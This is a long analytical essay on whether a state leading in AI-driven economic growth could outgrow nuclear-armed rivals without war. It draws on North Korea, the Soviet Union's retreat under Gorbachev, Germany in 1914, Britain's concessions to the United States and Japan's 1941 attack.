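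North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and five more by 2017, despite increasingly severe United Nations sanctions. Its economy is about the size of Iceland's, but President Trump met its leader three times in 2018 and 2019 and could not get him to disarm. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russian reserves, but Russia was still fighting three years later. Russia's arsenal also limited what the stronger side would do. President Biden refused to send American troops to Ukraine because he said a direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be World War III.

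Nuclear weapons may not fully explain this resistance. North Korea defied the United States for decades before it had a bomb, protected by China and by artillery within range of Seoul. Winter-Levy notes that the United States also failed to impose its will on North Vietnam and the Taliban, neither of which had nuclear weapons. These cases suggest that even overwhelming economic superiority is a poor way to make a determined government obey, whether or not that government has nuclear weapons.

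Cases like North Korea are weaker evidence about what a leader could do after an industrial explosion. The United States has never devoted most of its output to overpowering North Korea, and a future leader might have technology that North Korea could neither copy nor counter. Winter-Levy was asked whether superintelligent AI could let a state coerce its nuclear peers by economic or other non-nuclear means. He agreed that new technologies might get around nuclear weapons, but he still expected deterrence to limit such coercion.

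### What a leader could do without coercion

A leader that is outgrowing its rivals may not need to coerce them. The United States wanted North Korea to give up its weapons and Russia to leave Ukraine, but a leader that only wanted to grow could leave both countries alone. It could get richer, defend its own territory and build factories on asteroids without asking a rival to give up anything its arsenal protects. It could also win over other countries, because their governments would have more to gain from its trade and investment than from a much poorer rival's.

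The leader would also have less to gain from coercion. Once it produced 99.9 per cent of world output, seizing the rest would add almost nothing to its wealth, so the gain would hardly justify even a small risk of losing several cities.

However, some aims depend on what happens inside a rival's borders. The leader might want to stop the rival from engineering a deadly virus or building an uncontrollable AI system. A state with a thousandth of world output could still run a laboratory capable of either. The leader might also want to end the rival's abuse of its own people or protect a neighbour that the rival wanted to conquer. In each case the leader would again face a contest of resolve, and the rival might have more at stake.

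The leading country could offer money instead of making threats. If its output were a thousand times the rival's, a tenth of 1 per cent of it would equal the rival's entire output. North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two nuclear reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, then collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. Payments can therefore buy useful restraint for a time, but a government that relies on nuclear weapons for its survival may not give them up at any price.

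A leading state that left its rivals alone would still face the risk of an accidental nuclear launch. Winter-Levy warns that states worried about losing their arsenals may let lower-ranking officers authorise a launch, or cut back radio contact that an enemy might intercept. Both steps help weapons survive an attack but make an unintended launch more likely. In January 1995, when Russia's economy was in deep decline, its radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. Officials activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before they realised the rocket was harmless. A poor state that fears for its deterrent could be more likely to start a war by mistake than a rich and confident one.

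So premise 4 holds fairly well for a leader that only wants wealth and most of the universe's unclaimed resources, but it fails for one that wants to control what every other government does.

### Could an outgrown state decay?

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a nuclear state without AI of its own would become obsolete. Its main example is Russia, which it describes as almost unable to compete in AI. In its scenario, the United States and China fill their territory with self-replicating factories, and Russia loses its economic influence, including its influence from oil and gas. Russia would be left with only the "binary and unreliable influence of nuclear weapons". Russia might eventually collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did, without anyone defeating it in war.

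China is less exposed because it develops its own AI. Even if the United States reached AGI first, China could probably automate its factories and use its own AI to protect its leaders from manipulation. It could also improve its nuclear forces enough to make an American first strike too uncertain. Each improvement would give China time to make the next. The essay's conclusion is that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time, which is useful only if the state can use it to develop AI.

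According to the essay, smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disempower because they have fewer warheads and depend more on outsiders, as North Korea does on China for coal and food. But China has not been able to use this dependence to control North Korea's weapons. It voted for United Nations sanctions after North Korea's nuclear tests, and the tests continued.

Russia's decline might also take a long time to begin. Binder expects oil to be the one resource that runs truly short in an industrial explosion, so Russia's exports could become more valuable before they became irrelevant. China might supply Russia with computing power and AI models, an exception the essay allows for. Russia would then depend heavily on China, but its people could still grow much richer while its share of world output shrank.

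Economic decline doesn't reliably bring down governments. North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Automation might make dictatorships more secure, because a ruler who can get income and police from machines needs less cooperation from the population. Binder compares the effect to oil wealth, which already lets some rulers ignore their people. An outgrown dictatorship might need only a modest supply of imported robots to stay in power.

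A political collapse would not remove the weapons, either. Russia inherited thousands of warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, and in a less orderly collapse the weapons might end up with generals or regional leaders whom nobody knew how to deter. Warheads and missiles need maintenance. For example, many warheads contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that decays by half about every 12 years. But North Korea has built and maintained an arsenal with one of the world's smaller economies.

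The obsolescence thesis therefore explains well how a rival could lose influence. A rival that sold and lent little would have few allies beyond those its weapons could protect, and its nuclear threats would be hard to believe in disputes over trade or distant countries. But the thesis is a much weaker reason to think that such a state would become harmless.

### Does growth eventually buy military dominance?

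A rival could become harmless if the leader turned its wealth into enough military power. In Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill suggest that reaching twice a rival's GDP could mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance.

The figure fits past growth. If a country's output doubles about every 30 years, an economy twice as large as another is where the smaller one would be in 30 years. But an economy can also be larger because it has more people or more factories of the same kind. By the same calculation, America's 15-fold advantage over Russia would represent nearly four doublings, or about 117 years of technology, and its thousandfold advantage over North Korea about 300 years, but neither country's weapons are that outdated. A larger economy therefore implies a technological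 lead only if better technology produced the growth and the leader kept that technology from spreading to rivals.

The first doublings of an industrial explosion might bring little new technology, because robots could build more of today's factories. Those doublings would still bring many more weapons. Binder expects a fully automated country to make more shells, drones and other arms than any rival could, and to need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would have four times as many drones. The extra drones would be a large advantage in a conventional war, but they would not stop a nuclear missile.

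Far greater wealth might pay for defences that are unaffordable now. Pimpale argues that deterrence has lasted because overcoming it costs too much, not because doing so is physically impossible. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on missile defences that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. That sum is more than a hundred times North Korea's annual output. If the American economy grew a thousandfold, it would produce $3.5 trillion in about an hour.

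The same growth could overcome a very unfavourable cost ratio. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 space-based interceptors to reliably stop one North Korean missile, because it would have to spread them around the planet. If each interceptor costs as much as a missile, and the rival spends 1 per cent of a year's output on missiles, the leader needs to spend 16 times the rival's annual output. That is more than the leader's whole annual output if its economy is 15 times the size of the rival's, but only 1.6 per cent of it if its economy is a thousand times the size.

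This calculation leaves out many ways around such a shield. A rival could build faster missiles, smuggle a warhead into a port or launch one from an underwater drone. The essay also mentions extreme last resorts, such as an engineered disease or a huge bomb that the rival would set off on its own soil to spread radioactive fallout across the world. Growth could reduce the harm from some of these by dispersing people over a much larger area or by paying for shelters, which Switzerland already has for its whole population. But a single warhead that got through would be enough to destroy a city.

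How much protection the leading state would need is partly a political question. According to Winter-Levy, most academics favour the theory of mutual assured destruction, under which destroying 90 per cent of an enemy's arsenal achieves little if the other 10 per cent can still devastate the attacker. American policy has long followed damage limitation instead, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. A state that took this view might decide it could coerce a rival long before its own people were safe from retaliation.

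The rival would also have time to respond. Winter-Levy points out that filling the oceans with sensors or building a large missile shield would be visible, unlike a secret improvement in software for analysing intelligence. The Trump administration estimates that its planned Golden Dome shield would take three years to build, which the essay calls generous. A rival could add warheads and decoys in that time. But if the leader's output doubled every year, its economy would be eight times as large after those three years, and a poor rival would find it harder to keep up with each new round of defences. China might keep pace for much longer because it could automate its own arms industry.

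If growth eventually leads to military dominance, outgrowing rivals only postpones the challenge to nuclear deterrence. The leader could threaten no one in the early years and later find that it had the means to disarm its rivals. It might choose not to disarm them, as the United States chose not to attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had nuclear weapons, partly because American leaders doubted that the public would tolerate an attack. In a November 2026 podcast published in Forethought's *ForeWord*, the former Forethought researcher Avi Parrack said he expected the United States to build the capability to break nuclear deterrence from space but refrain from using it.

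Such restraint would avoid a war, but it would not preserve the rival's independence the way its own deterrent does now. The rival's safety would depend on every future American government making the same choice, so the rival would still have a reason to act while its weapons worked.

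## Why did the Soviet Union accept relative economic decline?

The Soviet Union offers the best historical support for premise 5, that rivals will not threaten nuclear war while the leader pulls ahead. By the 1980s it had the world's largest nuclear arsenal and an economy that was falling behind America's. Between 1988 and 1991 it cut half a million troops, gave up its allies in Eastern Europe and finally dissolved, and as far as the record shows it never threatened nuclear war to prevent any of this. Other declining powers would probably retreat too if economic decline left Soviet leaders little choice. But an AI leader couldn't count on its rivals doing the same if the Soviet retreat depended on Mikhail Gorbachev or on how slowly the gap widened.

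### How far behind it fell

Planners rather than markets set Soviet prices, so any figure for the size of the economy is partly guesswork. The table shows estimates of Soviet output as a share of American output from the CIA and the economic historian Angus Maddison.

| Year | CIA, estimates made in 1970 and 1984 | Maddison, later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1960 | 48% | 41% |
| 1970 | 55% | 44% |
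| 1975 | 58% | 45% |
| Early 1980s | 55% | 40% |
| 1990 | – | 34% |

The CIA later revised its estimates, putting the Soviet economy's peak at 57 per cent of America's, in 1970. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan claimed that the CIA had made the Soviet economy look three times its true size, which would put it below a fifth of America's. Trachtenberg (2018), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, finds the evidence for such low figures weak, since a country that poor could not have built the Soviet armed forces.

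The estimates differ less on the trend. A secret CIA paper, *USSR* (1987), put growth at over 4 per cent a year between 1960 and 1975 and a little above 2 per cent after that. The Soviet Union had grown mainly by adding workers and machines, and the Harvard economist Abram Bergson saw in the 1960s why this could not last. If the workforce grows slowly and productivity hardly rises, the stock of machinery has to grow faster than output, so investment takes an ever larger share of output. By the CIA's figures, that share rose from 23 per cent in the late 1950s to 27 per cent in 1969, but growth still slowed.

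The Soviet Union fell behind slowly. In the decade before Gorbachev took office in 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. At that rate, the ratio of Soviet to American output would take about 70 years to halve.

The military burden was more pressing. A country with half its rival's output has to spend twice as large a share of that output to match the rival's forces. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, put Soviet defence spending at 15 to 20 per cent of output in the early 1980s, when the United States spent about 6 per cent. Gorbachev reportedly saw a secret estimate of a third. It is less clear that this spending caused the slowdown, because CIA figures show a heavier burden in the early 1950s, when the economy was growing fast, than in the 1960s.

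### What Soviet leaders knew

In 1961 the Communist Party's programme promised to overtake American production per person by the end of the decade. The leadership soon had reason to doubt that promise. Trachtenberg describes confidential reports from the 1960s onwards that criticised the economy's performance, including one that Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin ordered from the Academy of Sciences in 1968. Anatoly Chernyaev, a party official who later advised Gorbachev, listened to Leonid Brezhnev discuss the economy in 1973 and wrote in his diary of "a gnawing feeling about the lack of prospects". Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB before he succeeded Brezhnev in 1982, trusted the CIA's figures more than Soviet ones. These men expected the economy to stagnate rather than collapse, and they accepted that prospect for well over a decade.

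Military officers worried more about technology. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States 8.7 million. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977 to 1984, argued publicly that electronics were making conventional weapons nearly as effective as nuclear ones. The American journalist Leslie Gelb later reported that Ogarkov told him in 1983, "We will never be able to catch up with you in modern arms" without an economic revolution. Ogarkov then wondered whether an economic revolution was possible without a political one.

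Gelb gave a blunter version in 2011, which RealClearWorld's *Reagan's Cold War Victory a Myth* (2011) reprints: "The Cold War is over, and you have won." He is the only witness to either remark, and he published the first nine years after the conversation. But the worry is well documented. Other senior officers proposed to catch up with American industry, rather than threaten it, through a crash programme in microelectronics on the scale of the one that produced Soviet hydrogen bombs and missiles.

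### Poland and the war scare of 1983

An early test came in Poland, where the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging Communist rule. Soviet troops had crushed similar challenges in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. At a Politburo meeting on 10 December 1981, Andropov ruled out sending troops into Poland, "even if Poland falls under the control of Solidarity". One of his reasons was that Western sanctions would hurt the Soviet economy.

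Trachtenberg (2014) concludes in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* that the retreat may have begun well before Gorbachev. The historian Mark Kramer, who published the Politburo notes in English, considered Andropov's remark an anomaly and thought Andropov would never have let the bloc go. Neither view was tested, because Poland's own government imposed martial law three days after the remark.

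Soviet leaders showed restraint in Poland while growing more afraid of the United States. In May 1981 Andropov told KGB officers that Washington might be preparing a surprise nuclear attack, and he started an intelligence programme, RYaN (from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack"), to look for signs of one. Officers in Western capitals had to watch blood banks and count lit windows in government buildings at night.

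A 1990 report by the US president's intelligence advisory board describes a computer model connected with RYaN that scored overall Soviet power, including the economy, against a fixed American score of 100. The KGB considered 60 safe and anything below 40 dangerously inferior, and by 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45. If the report is right, some Soviet officials believed that falling behind made an attack on them more likely. The report is weaker evidence that anyone would have started a war because of the score.

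In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Tension was already high. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had correctly dismissed a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. The first American Pershing II missiles, which could reach the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, were due in West Germany in November. In the exercise's scenario, fighting spread from Yemen to Syria and Iran, and Soviet forces then took Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway (Miles, 2021, *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*).

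Historians disagree about how close the superpowers came to war in 1983. Jones (2008), in *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation*, calls that year's events a dangerous and secret nuclear confrontation. According to The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, the American general Leonard Perroots may have prevented a nuclear war by choosing not to respond when he heard that Soviet forces had gone on high nuclear alert. The 1990 report concluded that the United States may have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

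The historian Simon Miles, the main sceptic, finds in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" during the exercise and that the Warsaw Pact's observers took the exercise calmly. The two accounts are partly compatible, since some air units could have gone on alert without any leader in Moscow considering war. Miles's evidence makes it hard to believe that the Politburo was close to ordering an attack, but it doesn't rule out an accident lower in the chain of command.

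Even on the alarming account, the danger was that frightened Soviet officers would mistake an exercise for an attack. The Soviet Union was not practising brinkmanship, because it made no demands and kept its alert secret, and a threat works only if the other side knows about it.

### Star Wars and Reykjavik

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced research into a shield against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". A working shield would have taken away the Soviet deterrent. The program was therefore the closest the Soviet Union came to facing a rival that might use its technological lead to make itself invulnerable.

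Andropov accused Reagan of trying to disarm the Soviet Union with his planned missile shield, and the Soviet arms industry won money for space weapons of its own. The largest, an 80-tonne prototype called Polyus, failed to reach orbit in 1987. But scientists led by the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov advised that the shield was much easier to defeat than to build. Decoys, extra warheads and missiles that finished their powered flight sooner would cost far less than the American system. To make retaliation more certain, the armed forces also tested Perimeter, a system that could pass launch orders to surviving missiles if an attack killed the leadership.

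Gorbachev also tried to negotiate limits on American missile defence. On 4 October 1986 he told the Politburo that a new round of the arms race would be "beyond our capabilities, and we will lose it". A week later, at Reykjavik, he offered Reagan a deal to halve both sides' long-range nuclear weapons, and the two men also discussed abolishing nuclear weapons altogether. In return, Gorbachev wanted the United States to confine its missile-defence work to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement.

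Reykjavik is the closest precedent for a lagging nuclear power asking the leader to stop developing a technology. Gorbachev made an offer rather than a threat, and gave way when the offer failed. In February 1987 he agreed to negotiate over intermediate-range missiles separately from the American missile shield. Under the treaty he signed that December, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, Ogarkov's successor, told the American secretary of state that he had accepted "such a lopsided deal" because his country was "in trouble".

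Gorbachev could safely give way because the American missile shield did not work and his scientists doubted that it ever would. The dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from exile, compared it to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany went around in 1940. Nobody knows what Gorbachev would have done if American tests had shown that the shield could work.

### The loss of Eastern Europe

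Gorbachev announced in December 1988 that he would cut the army by half a million men. Over the following year, Communist governments fell from Poland to Romania while hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops in East Germany stayed in their barracks. By October 1990 East Germany had united with West Germany and become part of NATO.

Although Eastern Europe was not Soviet territory, the Soviet Union had taken it at the end of a war that killed about 27 million Soviet people, and had twice invaded an ally to keep control. Many people in the West assumed it would fight again. The political scientist William Wohlforth finds it unsurprising that the Soviet Union did not use force in 1989, because the cost had already deterred its leaders from doing so in Poland, and they had less money by 1989. The bloc had also become expensive, because the Soviet Union sold its allies oil and raw materials on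 generous terms and in return got goods it could hardly have sold elsewhere.

In August 1991 the defence minister, the head of the KGB and other hard-liners detained Gorbachev and seized power for three days to keep the Soviet Union together. They had more reason than anyone to resist the country's decline, but they did not use the nuclear weapons they controlled to demand anything from the West.

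### Why did it retreat?

Brooks and Wohlforth argue that decline forced the retreat. They point out that Gorbachev began by raising planned military spending, escalating the war in Afghanistan and sending more arms to allies in poorer countries. He turned to large one-sided concessions only around 1988, when his attempt to speed up the economy had clearly failed.

They also find that many hard-liners saw the same problem. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who joined the 1991 coup, recalled agreeing in 1985 that there was nothing left to invest in the economy and that defence spending had to fall. Another plotter, Gorbachev's chief of staff Valery Boldin, blamed the technology gap partly on the country's isolation from world markets. By then, Western companies were sharing research and spreading production across many countries, while the Soviet Union had to make almost everything within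 its own bloc. Conservatives therefore had no convincing alternative, because the old remedy of pouring resources into one military project would have left the country just as isolated.

The main rival explanation emphasises ideas and personalities. The political scientist Robert English traces the change to a generation of Soviet intellectuals who had come to see their country as part of the West. He argues that Soviet leaders faced much less domestic pressure than elected ones would have, and could believe until very late that the system was stable. In his view, retreat was therefore not their only option. Kramer similarly notes that the Politburo was already anxiously discussing relative decline in 1980, yet none of Gorbachev's three predecessors would have considered liberalising as he did.

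English and Kramer have a strong point about timing. Soviet leaders had known about the slowdown since the 1960s, yet they still invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Brooks and Wohlforth's economic figures do not quite fit a forced retreat either. Output was still growing by about 2 per cent in 1988, when Gorbachev announced his troop cuts, and it did not fall sharply until 1990. Gorbachev also created some of the pressure that drove him to retreat, because his campaign against alcohol cut tax revenue and so helped raise the budget deficit from 2.4 per cent of output in 1986 to 11 per cent in 1989.

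Economic decline probably explains why the old policy had so few effective defenders. The retreat went as far as it did, with so little violence, because of Gorbachev's convictions. Another leader might have cut the army and held Eastern Europe by force for another decade, as North Korea's rulers have kept their system going in far worse poverty. But holding Eastern Europe would not have required nuclear threats against the United States, so peace with the United States did not depend entirely on Gorbachev.

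The Soviet Union's nuclear arsenal made retreat safer. Its stockpile grew from roughly 12,000 warheads in 1970 to 40,000 in 1986, while its economy was in relative decline. Brooks and Wohlforth mention this only in a footnote, where they say that nuclear weapons gave a "margin of safety" and made retrenchment easier to accept. Because the arsenal was secure before and after 1985, it can't explain the timing of the policy change, but it may well explain why so few generals treated the loss of Poland or East Germany as the first step towards an invasion of Russia.

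By Gorbachev's time, few Soviet leaders expected an invasion. According to Chernyaev, Gorbachev believed that nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. This belief is hard to separate from the arsenal's effect, because a leader with 40,000 warheads can trust his neighbours at little risk. Only a few years separated the fears behind RYaN from Gorbachev's optimism, which shows how quickly such confidence can change.

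Soviet leaders also thought they could reverse the decline. Shortly before taking office, Gorbachev said that faster growth would let the country enter the new millennium as a great power. Until 1989 his advisers hoped that NATO and the Warsaw Pact would both be dissolved and that the Soviet Union would remain one of two superpowers. Soviet leaders accepted a series of losses, each time to save money or win Western cooperation so that the economy could recover. No Soviet leader had to decide whether to accept permanent inferiority, which is what a country with an AI lead would be asking its rivals to accept.

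### What an AI-driven gap would change

A rival to an AI leader might start in much the same position as the Soviet Union. It would have a working deterrent and little reason to expect an invasion, and the leader would not be claiming its territory. It might even be better off if it had no costly empire to support and its people were still getting richer.

The largest difference from the Soviet case would be speed. If a rival started with half of the leader's output, as the Soviet Union roughly did, and the leader's economy doubled every year while the rival's grew by 3 per cent, the ratio of the rival's output to the leader's would halve in just over a year instead of 70. The rival would also soon be unable to keep up by spending a larger share of its output on defence. If it spent 18 per cent and the leader spent 6 per cent, it could match the leader only while its economy was at least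 a third as large, and it would fall below that after about seven months. Deterrence doesn't require equal spending, but the Soviet Union had decades of rough military equality in which to get used to being poorer, and this rival would not.

The rival would also have less time to learn. Soviet leaders gave up the old policy only after twenty years of reports, several failed reforms and a change of generation. An industrial explosion might happen so fast that the leaders in power at the start would have to make every important decision, as if the ageing Politburo that ordered RYaN had never been replaced.

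A rival's confidence in its arsenal might not last either. Velikhov's group could judge Star Wars because Soviet physicists understood lasers and rockets about as well as American physicists did. A rival several years behind in AI could not be so sure that decoys would defeat a shield it did not understand, or that its submarines were still hidden. Even if its scientists gave the same reassuring advice, its leaders would know that the advice might be wrong.

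Gorbachev's choice to open the economy to the West might also be unavailable to a state that falls behind in AI. He legalised foreign investment in 1987 and allowed majority foreign ownership of joint ventures in December 1988, because he wanted Western technology as well as goodwill. Reformers could tell hard-liners that better relations with the West were the only way to catch up. If Davidson is right that a leader has to hoard its technology to outgrow others, reformers in a rival state would have much less to promise.

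We can't tell from one case which of these conditions mattered most, because the Soviet Union had all of them at once. We also can't conclude that the risk was low. If a false alarm in 1983 had led to war, the same economic decline would now count as evidence against premise 5.

Gorbachev set out to save the Soviet system, but within seven years the party had lost power and the state had broken up. In a speech in late 2012, Xi Jinping reportedly told Chinese officials that nobody had been man enough to stand up and resist when the Soviet party fell. A government that sees the Soviet retreat as a fatal loss of nerve may be less willing to repeat it, even if its weapons are as secure as the Soviet Union's were.

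## What have other declining powers done?

Most great powers that have fallen behind since 1870 cut back rather than fight, as the Soviet Union did. The political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent compared 18 cases in *Graceful Decline?* (2011). They ranked the great powers by GDP and counted a case whenever one lost its place for at least five years. In 11 to 15 cases, the declining power retrenched, meaning it reduced its commitments to match its reduced means. War broke out near the change in rank in one to four of the 18 cases (6 to 22 per cent).

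Declining powers were also more cautious than other great powers. *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, the two researchers' summary for Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that declining powers raised military spending by an average of 2.2 per cent over five years, compared with 8.4 per cent for other great powers. They were also 26 per cent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state. Six of the 15 declining powers that retrenched regained their old rank, and none regained it without retrenching.

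MacDonald and Parent shortened the list to 16 cases in their book *Twilight of the Titans* (2018). The Federalist's *The Case For Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment After Trump* (2019) quotes their count of two declining powers that kept their existing policies and one that expanded, which leaves 13 that retrenched.

Even the low estimate of 6 per cent would be an alarming risk if the war could be nuclear. MacDonald and Parent's choice of cases may also make decline look safer than it is. *Decline or Renewal?* (2019), by the historian Philip Zelikow, points out that measuring decline by GDP leaves out Germany in 1914, whose leaders were deeply worried about falling behind Russia. A government that starts a preventive war usually acts before it loses its rank, so a list of countries that have already lost theirs could miss some of the most important wars. Zelikow would prefer to study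 every period when a great power seriously debated its own decline. But he expects that such a list, though perhaps three times as long, would still support MacDonald and Parent's main conclusion.

The 16 cases also come from at most seven countries, since two of the nine great powers in the study, the United States and China, never declined by its measure. Defense One's *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* (2018) notes that Britain is the declining power in six of the cases and Germany the rising power in eight, so the pattern may partly reflect how those two countries behave. The same review argues that losing first place is worse than slipping from third to fifth, because the leading state sets the rules for everyone else. This objection would matter most if China became the AI leader, since the United States would then be losing first place.

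### Does deeper decline make war more likely?

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that states with the strongest armed forces start major wars when they expect deep and inevitable decline. He distinguishes military power, economic power, and potential power, such as the population and raw materials that a state could later turn into output. A state that leads in military power but trails in the other two has the most reason to fight, because it can't expect to regain a lost lead. A rising state should wait, since it could win more easily later. Copeland finds that declining powers brought on seven major wars before 1900.

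MacDonald and Parent predict nearly the opposite, that the faster a state declines, the more drastically it retrenches. They argue that war is a poor remedy because deep decline usually comes from social and economic weaknesses that a victory abroad doesn't fix. Sparta defeated Athens but never recovered its power, and soon lost to Thebes. A declining state also has reason to wait, because its challenger may run into trouble at home or take on burdensome commitments.

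An industrial explosion would weaken both these objections. An early attack on the leader's chip factories and power stations might stop its growth for a time, and a rival that expected the leader's output to double every year could hardly count on the leader running into trouble. Nuclear retaliation is a much stronger reason for the rival not to attack.

The deepest declines in MacDonald and Parent's study are not very reassuring. They call a decline deep if a country's share of the great powers' combined GDP falls by more than four percentage points in five years. In *衰落大国战略收缩的机理*, a Chinese review of their book, Ma (马, 2020) points out that the two deep declines the book examines in detail, Russia from 1903 and France from 1925, fit the theory poorly. Russia refused to reform thoroughly at home, and France failed to build alliances strong enough to contain Germany. Both retrenched less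 than the theory predicts and later suffered disastrous defeats. Ma also complains that the book mostly explains how declining states retrench and largely assumes that they will.

In a world of several great powers, Copeland expects only a state with clear military superiority to start a major war, which rules out Russia and North Korea. In a world of two great powers, a declining state might attack even if it is only about as strong as the other, or somewhat weaker. The United States and China come closest to being such a pair today. Copeland also argues that in each major crisis of the early Cold War, the state that foresaw its own decline started the dangerous phase. This argument is more relevant to premise 5 than his claim about war, because a rival could create a crisis without intending to fight.

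### Germany in 1914

Germany before the First World War is the best-known example of a country that may have fought because it feared decline. By one estimate that Copeland cites, its military power nearly equalled that of Britain, France and Russia combined. But Russia had about two and a half times Germany's population, was industrialising quickly, and had begun a military build-up that it planned to finish in 1917. Germany's foreign minister later recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, told him in spring 1914 that Russia would be too strong in two or three years and that Germany should fight before then.

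The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had similar worries. On 7 July 1914, just after Germany had promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, he talked with his aide Kurt Riezler. Riezler's diary, which Zelikow quotes, records their concern that Russia's military power was growing rapidly while Austria-Hungary weakened. But Zelikow concludes that Bethmann "was not planning a preventive war" and was trying, without much thought, to strengthen an ally.

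The political scientist John Vasquez, in *Was the first world war a preventive war?*, sets a stricter test than Copeland does. He would call the war preventive only if fear of a future shift in power was the main cause and any other causes were clearly secondary. Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia is another possible explanation for how the war began. The German historian Fritz Fischer blamed Germany but traced its aggression to instability at home, a thesis that Trachtenberg criticises in an essay for H-Diplo/ISSF.

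Jack Snyder (2014) points out in *Better Now Than Later* that all of the continental great powers saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war. A shift in power that hurts one side helps the other, so at least some of these governments must have misjudged the trend or had other reasons for thinking the moment was good. The actual balance of power therefore can't fully explain why they fought.

Most of these critics would accept that German leaders feared Russia, but they disagree about whether that fear caused the war. German leaders feared the troops Russia would have by a particular date and the railways that would carry them to the border. Russia's economic growth mattered because it paid for both.

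Recovery also made Russia less willing to compromise. It had backed down in several Balkan crises between 1908 and 1913, and Zelikow argues that its leaders now felt strong enough to be tough in the next one. An AI leader might become more assertive in the same way, which could make ordinary disputes with rivals more dangerous even if nobody objected to its growth.

### Britain gives way to the United States

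Britain let the United States overtake it peacefully. By Maddison's estimates, the two economies were about the same size in 1870, and America's was 2.3 times as large by 1913. According to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*, American industry's lead over Britain in output per worker also grew, from 50 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent on the eve of the First World War.

Britain and the United States came close to a serious confrontation in 1895, when President Grover Cleveland insisted on involving the United States in a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana. Britain agreed to arbitration. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to share control of any canal across Central America, and in 1903 the British judge on a tribunal sided with the Americans against Canada over the Alaskan border. Britain then withdrew most of its warships from the Americas. Admiral Sir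 John Fisher, who was running the navy by then, explained the policy: "We cannot have everything or be strong everywhere."

Britain had good reasons to give way to the United States. None of the concessions put Britain itself in danger, whereas Germany was building a battle fleet across the North Sea. British investors also owned a great deal of American railway stock, and Canada would have been very hard to defend. In return, Britain gained a friend that fought on its side in both world wars.

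Defense One calls this the only peaceful transfer of the leading position in history, so it is a weak basis for a general rule. A rival of an AI leader might also lack Britain's reason for accepting such a transfer. Russia could conceivably come to fear either China or the United States more than the other and befriend the one it feared less, but China has no third country to fear more than the United States.

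### Japan and the oil embargo

Japan attacked the United States in December 1941 with an economy about a fifth as large. Benjamin Fordham notes that many Japanese leaders thought they would probably lose (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues 2016, a roundtable on a later book by Copeland).

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. When it moved troops into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japanese assets, which in practice ended the oil sales. Japan's navy had reserves for less than two years. The American government wanted Japan to leave China before trade resumed, and Japan's leaders thought they would lose their standing as a great power by withdrawing. In 1940 Congress had also ordered a naval expansion of about 70 per cent, which Japan couldn't match. Japan's leaders decided to seize the oil fields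 of the Dutch East Indies and to cripple the American Pacific fleet so that it couldn't interfere.

Copeland considers this a preventive war, which Jack Levy defines in *Preventive War* as using military force to forestall an adverse shift in power between two states. Copeland argues that trade barriers during the Depression had already led Japan to expect economic and military decline. More generally, he argues that trade keeps the peace only while states expect trade to continue.

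Fordham doubts that expectations about trade explain enough. Assassinations had helped put uncompromising men in charge of Japan, and he suggests other leaders might have chosen differently. He also objects that Copeland studied only wars, crises and the years leading up to them, and so left out peaceful relationships such as Britain's with the United States after 1896.

The American economy had been much larger than Japan's for decades without provoking an attack. The oil embargo gave Japan's leaders a deadline, because their navy would soon run out of fuel. American controls on chip exports are milder, because China's existing factories and armed forces can run without the best AI chips. But if a country's industry came to depend on AI run in the leading country's data centres, the leading country could shut that industry down far faster than an oil embargo could, and threatening to do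 so might provoke an attack like Japan's.

### American debates about striking first

The United States considered preventive attacks when it was the richer and stronger side. Zelikow dates the main debate about attacking the Soviet Union to 1949–1954, though some officials raised the idea earlier. In early 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the atomic bomb, wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy the nuclear plants of any country that was not a firm ally.

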